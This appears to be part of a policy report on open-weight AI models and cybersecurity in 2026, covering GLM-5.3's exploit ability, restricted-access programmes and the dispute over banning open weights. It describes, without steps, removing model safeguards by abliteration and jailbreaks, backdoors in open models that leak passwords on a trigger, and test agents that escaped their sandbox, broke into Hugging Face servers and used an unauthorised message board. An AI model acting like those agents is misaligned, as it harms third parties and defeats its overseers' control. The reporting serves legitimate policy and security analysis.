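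CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. It estimated a four-month gap, which is consistent with Anthropic's result, since four months before August was April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The American models in CAISI's comparison included some that only vetted users could use. The gap had been about the same for the previous release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which has less of a stake in the rivalry between American and Chinese companies, also tested GLM-5.3 and found that it was more than twice as capable of developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

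Z.ai could not easily have argued, as OpenAI had for gpt-oss, that its release added little to the risk from models already available. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that had overtaken GLM-5.2, scored 32% on ExploitBench when CAISI tested it, and Z.ai reported almost exactly the same score for it. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, so it was a large step beyond anything attackers could already download.

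### How long the safeguards lasted

GLM-5.3 refused a direct malicious request in Anthropic's tests. Fasano and colleagues bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Irregular did not report any refusals on its offensive tasks.

Anthropic's testers also modified a copy of GLM-5.3 to see how often it would still refuse harmful requests. On two of three sets of these requests, the refusal rate fell from over 90% to about 3% and 2%. The modified copy lost little of its general scientific ability. Other developers had published modified versions within days of the model's release, so users could get one without knowing how to make it.

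Z.ai could therefore have achieved little by spending longer on safeguards. A longer delay would have helped mainly by giving software makers more time to fix their code.

### What the head start was worth

Defenders had 20 weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights, and many Glasswing partners had started several weeks before the announcement. The partners used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Finding these flaws protects users only once someone fixes them, and there appears to be no public total of how many the partners had fixed by late August.

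The closest figure is for open-source software and includes work outside Glasswing. By early November, ten weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported. Large partners such as Apple and Microsoft probably did better with their own products, since they have paid engineers and can send updates to users automatically.

An example with invented numbers shows how much repair speed matters. Suppose defenders find 500 flaws a week for 20 weeks before attackers get a similar model, and each flaw takes 13 weeks to fix. By then, only the flaws found in the first seven weeks would be fixed, 3,500 out of 10,000. Another two weeks' delay would raise that to 4,500. If each fix took four weeks, 8,000 would be fixed with no extra delay. Shortening repairs by a week gets as many flaws fixed in time as lengthening the head start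 by a week, and it doesn't require keeping the model from anyone.

Users then have to install the fixes. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a researcher gave GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and a second known one. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours. The work would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices and took 20 minutes of the researcher's time. A browser that updates itself may be safe by then, but a hospital scanner or factory controller that nobody has updated for a year is in more danger than before, because the published patch can show an attacker where to look.

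Restricting Mythos Preview also could not keep all such abilities from attackers. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without it. It also reported that Aisle, a security company, said its own system had beaten Mythos in several tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded similar jumps in ability in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same month. The 20 weeks were valuable only because the other companies with such models also kept their weights private.

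Even so, Glasswing was probably much better than simply withholding the model. Z.ai would presumably have released GLM-5.3 anyway, and defenders would have reached August without the 10,000 reports. AISI likewise pointed out that open-weight models take months to catch up with the best closed ones, and that people with access to the closed models can use that time to prepare.

### Who chooses the defenders

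All eleven of Anthropic's launch partners are headquartered in the United States, and most are among the largest companies in the world. Many people outside the programme still benefited, because a fix to Linux or Windows protects everyone who installs it. But regional hospitals and water companies also depend on specialised software that none of the partners maintains. Independent researchers, smaller security firms and foreign governments had no obvious way to join, although Anthropic invited open-source maintainers to apply.

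The US Commerce Department's June directive gave foreign organisations another reason to doubt they could rely on such access. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* described the suspension of Fable 5 as an opportunity for Z.ai. A restriction meant to help defenders may therefore lead some of them to choose open-weight models instead.

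Selective access also gives a private company considerable power over others. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the partners, sell security products and got a tool that smaller competitors could not use. Amazon and Google, also partners, are investors in Anthropic. Each of them runs software that many people depend on, so there were good reasons to include them, but outsiders cannot tell how much commercial ties influenced the choice. As with GPT-2's outside testers, fear of losing access could also discourage partners from criticising the company.

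Rowan Zellers had similar misgivings about choosing who could have the largest Grover model. Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem and suggested that an independent body might eventually be best suited to such work. The application process it introduced in October is an improvement, but the company still decides who qualifies. It could add the kind of protections that the appeals panel in Bernstein's case found missing from encryption licensing: clear criteria, a deadline and an appeal to someone outside the company.

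Refusals can also hinder defenders during an emergency. When Hugging Face was investigating a breach involving OpenAI's models, the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. A filter that checks only the request can't reliably distinguish someone studying an attack from someone preparing one. A verified account would solve this problem, but only if the defender had obtained it before the breach.

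Lawfare went further, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommended that governments prepare for a world where anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, mainly by improving their own security and that of companies. This is good advice, and GLM-5.3 made it more urgent. But it is not a reason to oppose Glasswing, which was an attempt to do some of that work early. Trying to keep such models from attackers forever would probably fail, but the question in April was whether a delay of a few months would be useful.

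A different objection is that the restricted model was never the most important one for ordinary crime. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled leading American models at long tasks and cost about half as much to run. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that most criminal groups are not held back by any one task, such as writing exploits, and that a privately run model could help them with many. They might use one to manage several break-ins at once. On this view, a fairly good model that nobody monitors is more useful to criminals than a better one whose maker can read their requests. That seems plausible, so comparisons based on exploits may miss much of what attackers gained from open weights before August.

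### Tested ability and actual attacks

The tests of GLM-5.3 took place in isolated or simulated environments. They show what the model can do under favourable conditions, but none involved an attack on a real victim. Someone robbing a company must also choose a target, avoid its security staff and turn access to its systems into money.

Harm from an open-weight model is also unusually difficult to measure. Anthropic has been able to report on criminals and spies who used Claude, but Z.ai has no record of what people do with downloaded copies of GLM-5.3. Investigators may recognise that software carried out an attack but not know which model it used. In August, before the weights of GLM-5.3 were public, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This is evidence of what attackers wanted to do,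 not of harm from this release. Download counts do not measure harm either, because they include downloads by a bank's security team as well as by a gang.

The benefits are easier to document because people who find flaws for defensive reasons usually report them. Z.ai publishes a ledger of its discoveries, and Anthropic's testers told the browser's maintainer about the flaws GLM-5.3 had found. A count of public reports would therefore tend to make the release look better than it was.

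By late October the leading American models had moved well ahead. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reported that GLM-5.3 still trailed them in Irregular's tests, and that Z.ai did not immediately comment on the findings. If open-weight models stay about four months behind, one that can hack as well as GPT-6 Astra could be available to everyone in early 2027. Many of the flaws that defenders reported in 2026 may still be unpatched then.

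## The 2026 dispute over open-weight models

When Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026, American companies and officials had spent a month arguing about whether the government should restrict open-weight models. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, had set off the argument in July by releasing Kimi K3, also an open-weight model. Moonshot said Kimi K3 still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at some work, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Kimi K3 also cost far less to use. Investors began to question America's lead in AI and its companies' huge spending on data centres.

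### The letter and the reply

By 20 July the press was reporting that officials had looked at ways to steer American companies away from Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists procurement rules, security warnings and the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have required Americans to get a government licence to access the models.

The industry answered on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged the government not to prohibit open weights. More than 70 companies signed in July, according to CBS News. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave the total as 235 by 2 August, and a later copy on Microsoft's website lists about 270. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so over the weekend. Anthropic did not sign, and David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused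 it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

Amodei replied in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought that stopping American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wanted tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on distillation, in which companies train their models on huge numbers of answers from a rival's model, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

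Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips for running open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and many of the start-ups that signed build products on models they could not afford to train. Google and OpenAI publish some open models but mainly sell access to closed ones, so signing went partly against their interests. Anthropic loses revenue whenever a customer switches to a model like Kimi K3. A ban would have helped it, as Amodei acknowledged, but so would the controls on chips and distillation that he proposed instead. The motives are therefore little help in deciding who was right.

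Amodei opposes banning open weights as a category, but he does not say what should happen to a model that fails his mandatory test. If its developer is not allowed to publish its weights, the effect on that model is the same as a ban. The test would also be harder for open models to pass, because a sensible tester would assume that users can remove the safeguards. That may be good policy for a dangerous model, but it gives companies that publish weights a reason to be wary of the proposal.

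### Whether weights are like source code

The letter's main analogy is with open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. Its signatories argue that when many people can examine a model, they will find and fix its weaknesses, as programmers do with published code.

Suppose a web server crashes whenever someone enters a very long password. A programmer who reads the code can find the single line that copies the password, see why it fails, add a length check and send the change to the maintainers. They test it and publish a new version, which most users' computers install automatically.

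Nobody can read a model's weights to learn why it gives a dangerous answer. Still, outsiders who have the weights can do much more than customers of a hosted service. They can record the model's internal activity, retrain it, and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. The tests that showed how easily GLM-5.3's safeguards can be removed depended on this kind of access. Such scrutiny mostly produces knowledge about a model and only sometimes leads to a repair.

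Scrutiny can also miss back doors. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and one rented processor to hide a back door in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The model leaked a project's passwords when it encountered a particular trigger while working as a coding assistant. The researchers thought almost none of the security tools companies now run would detect this. In another experiment, researchers planted a back door by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Such a back door is harder to find than a strange instruction in source code, because a tester who never happens on the trigger will see a model that behaves normally.

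Most developers of open-weight models do not disclose their training data either, so outsiders cannot check what went into the weights. In this respect, weights are closer to object code than to source code. Microsoft and Nvidia, two of the letter's leading supporters, recommend in their guidance that companies use digital signatures to confirm that a file matches the one the developer published. Signatures protect against tampering by third parties, but not against something the developer put in the file.

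The analogy is weakest when it comes to repairs. A developer can publish corrected weights, but the old copies remain on other people's machines, and anyone who has adapted the model to their own work must adapt the corrected version too. Microsoft and Nvidia warn that retraining and redistributing a model may be too slow to keep up with new threats, and suggest surrounding it with filters that a company can change quickly.

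Old copies of ordinary software also go unpatched, but the person running the old version is usually the one at risk, and so has a reason to update. The same is true of a model with a back door. If the flaw is that a model will help with a cyberattack, however, the person with the old copy may be the attacker, who has good reason to keep it. The analogy with software therefore works fairly well for flaws that endanger a model's users, but not for those that endanger everyone else.

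Amodei rejected the idea that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. The signatories had made a weaker claim, that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. Even so, a possible benefit is weak justification for a decision that nobody can reverse.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The letter's practical argument is that defenders need models about as capable as the ones attackers use. Its best example was a break-in two weeks earlier.

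OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full capability. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet, but they got online through a previously unknown flaw in the program that supplied them with software packages. They guessed that Hugging Face, which also hosts datasets, might hold the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed publicly. Other agents then exploited flaws in the way the company processes datasets and ran commands on dozens of its servers. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

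Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Its security team had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the attackers had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first sent the log to leading hosted models. It was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that it said would usually take days. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were behind the attack, and said so publicly the next day.

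The case is good evidence that filters can hinder honest defenders while they respond to an attack, but weaker evidence that defenders need tools as capable as the attacker's. Hugging Face needed a model that would not refuse. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best American models at hacking and almost certainly less capable than the model that broke in, but it was enough because reading a log is easier than carrying out the attack it records.

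Verified access could have provided that, if the company had arranged it beforehand with one of the providers it tried. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its programme that lets vetted security teams use its models with fewer restrictions.

But the log also contained stolen credentials, and using GLM-5.2 kept them in-house. With any hosted model, Hugging Face would have had to send them to another company. If it had chosen OpenAI, it would have sent the evidence to the developer of the attacking agents. The victim of a break-in cannot assume that this is safe, though here it might have been harmless or even useful. A developer could instead let vetted defenders run a closed model on their own machines, which would keep the data private without giving the weights to everyone. The developer would then face the risk of leaks, as the maker of Cobalt Strike does.

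Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised others to prepare for an attack by testing a model they can run themselves and keeping it ready. This advice is sensible for a company with AI engineers and plenty of processors. A small hospital has neither, and would probably benefit more from a verified account and someone to call for help.

The letter's argument about defenders concerns only cybersecurity, and the signatories did not mention biological weapons. Amodei thought this mattered because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years even at the pace of the American programme that produced the Covid-19 vaccines. During an outbreak, a hospital would gain very little from having the same model as the attacker. This is a sound objection to any general rule that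 equal access favours defenders, but it depends on models giving attackers much more practical help than laboratory trials found in 2025.

### Concentration, control and privacy

The signatories also argued that closed models leave critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". A fault, a price rise or a government order at one provider can affect millions of people, as Fable's users had found in June. Anyone with a copy of an open model can keep running it whatever happens to its maker.

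Amodei agreed that open weights increase competition, at least for some uses. His main fear about concentrated power was that an authoritarian government would build the strongest AI and use it for military superiority or repression. Whether anyone publishes the weights does not affect that risk, and he thought the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to China's army and security services. This argument responds to people who want to ban open weights on national security grounds, but it does not really answer the signatories, who were worried about the power of companies like his.

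Open weights spread that power only partly. Few companies can afford to train a model like Kimi K3, and they can stop publishing whenever they like, leaving everyone else with the last version. Large models also need expensive chips, which many people can only rent from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which signed the letter. A published model lets customers switch between these companies, which is valuable, but most customers still have to pay someone for the use of chips.

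The least disputed argument for open weights is that they offer control and privacy. A company that runs its own model can adapt it, keep data on its own systems and avoid sudden changes in price or in the model's behavior. Amodei conceded that open weights give customers greater control. Even a company that uses a Chinese model need not send data to China. Airbnb told Reuters that it used a limited number of Chinese models, all through approved American hosts.

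These users take on work that a provider would otherwise do. Microsoft and Nvidia point out that many open models come only as files, so companies may have to supply their own filters and monitoring. The files can also be dangerous, because one common format can run hidden commands when someone opens it. A bank can handle this work and risk, but a school that chose an open model because it was cheap may not know that it has to.

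### Recall, safeguards and monitoring

The signatories wrote that weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control of them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They did not deny that publication is irreversible, but they disagreed with Amodei about what to do about these risks. In their letter, they asked for evaluation and for protections tied to demonstrated harms. Amodei wanted testing before release, so that nobody would have to assume the results in advance.

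On this point Amodei has the better argument. Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense for a hosted model, which its maker can correct or withdraw. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted the research model and cut off its own researchers' access. None of that would have helped if the weights had been public. The signatories' best reply is that tests can overstate danger, as the biology tests of 2025 seem to have done, and that mandatory tests would then block the release of models that pose little danger. That is a reason to design the tests carefully and to give developers a way to challenge the results.

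Nobody in the dispute seriously denied that users can remove an open model's safeguards. One common method, called abliteration, compares a model's internal activity when it refuses a request with its activity when it complies, then edits the weights to cancel the difference. CBS News searched Hugging Face for "abliterated" and found more than 8,000 models, though many are probably small or near copies of one another.

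Supporters of open weights can answer that hosted models are not secure either. Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems, got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to describe bombs and nerve agents by manipulating its instructions, without changing its weights. Customers can attack closed models in the same way, but only the provider of a hosted model can then block the attack for everyone.

A provider can also notice misuse. Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported the accounts. It could do this because it can examine what its customers ask, which a hospital or a newspaper may want to avoid. When people run open weights themselves, the developer cannot see what they ask. This gives honest users the privacy that the signatories promised, but it also keeps the developer from seeing misuse, which was Amodei's concern.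 No safeguard inside the model can preserve that privacy and also let the developer see misuse.

Holding a model's weights lets a company monitor the model, but does not guarantee that it will do so effectively. OpenAI controlled the agents that broke into Hugging Face. It acknowledged that one of its teams had seen agents using an unauthorised message board in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related incident in July did not know about this. This supports the signatories' point that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see.

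### What governments did

The American government had chosen voluntary testing before the dispute began. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order directs agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking ability, and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence for publishing a model. It also directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to AI tools for defence, which could prevent another defender from being locked out.

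The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, but the resulting framework reportedly does. No official text is public, so this account relies on unnamed sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials showed the framework to companies on 4 August, that it covered only closed models, and that it stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that officials told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open models would be exempt. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described plans to include powerful open-weight models after all. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

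Exempting Chinese models made little practical difference, since Moonshot had no obvious reason to volunteer. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Exempting American open models is harder to defend. Thirty days of testing are most useful when the developer cannot withdraw the model after release, but an exemption would limit the review to models that their developers can still correct. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours, but a voluntary review would not have been formal regulation.

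By mid-November officials had still not restricted Chinese open models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* carried a Reuters report that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies say on their websites which Chinese models they use. Disclosure would embarrass some businesses but would not affect anyone who downloads a model to commit a crime. The government did act on chips, with its November rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies, one of the approaches Amodei had favoured.

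In Congress, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act would promote American open models without banning foreign ones. Representative Gabe Evans introduced it on 27 August, and a House subcommittee approved it on 1 September and sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. According to Evans' office (*Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to identify what keeps people from adopting American open models. It would also have to publish an assessment of models from foreign adversaries, including their safeguards against misuse and any help they might give with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The bill requires that assessment only for foreign models, although a criminal can remove the safeguards from an American model just as easily.

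The European Union came closer to what Amodei wanted. Its AI Act exempts developers of freely licensed open-weight models from some paperwork, unless a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer could stay below that figure by distilling a stronger model, so the European Commission can also designate a model based on its abilities. Developers of models with systemic risk, open or closed, must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. They do the testing themselves and don't need permission to publish.

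These duties also apply to a Chinese company that offers its model in the European Union. Under the Act, the Commission could enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026. The Commission may also ask a developer to recall a model, though Moonshot could do little more than delete Kimi K3 from its own pages.
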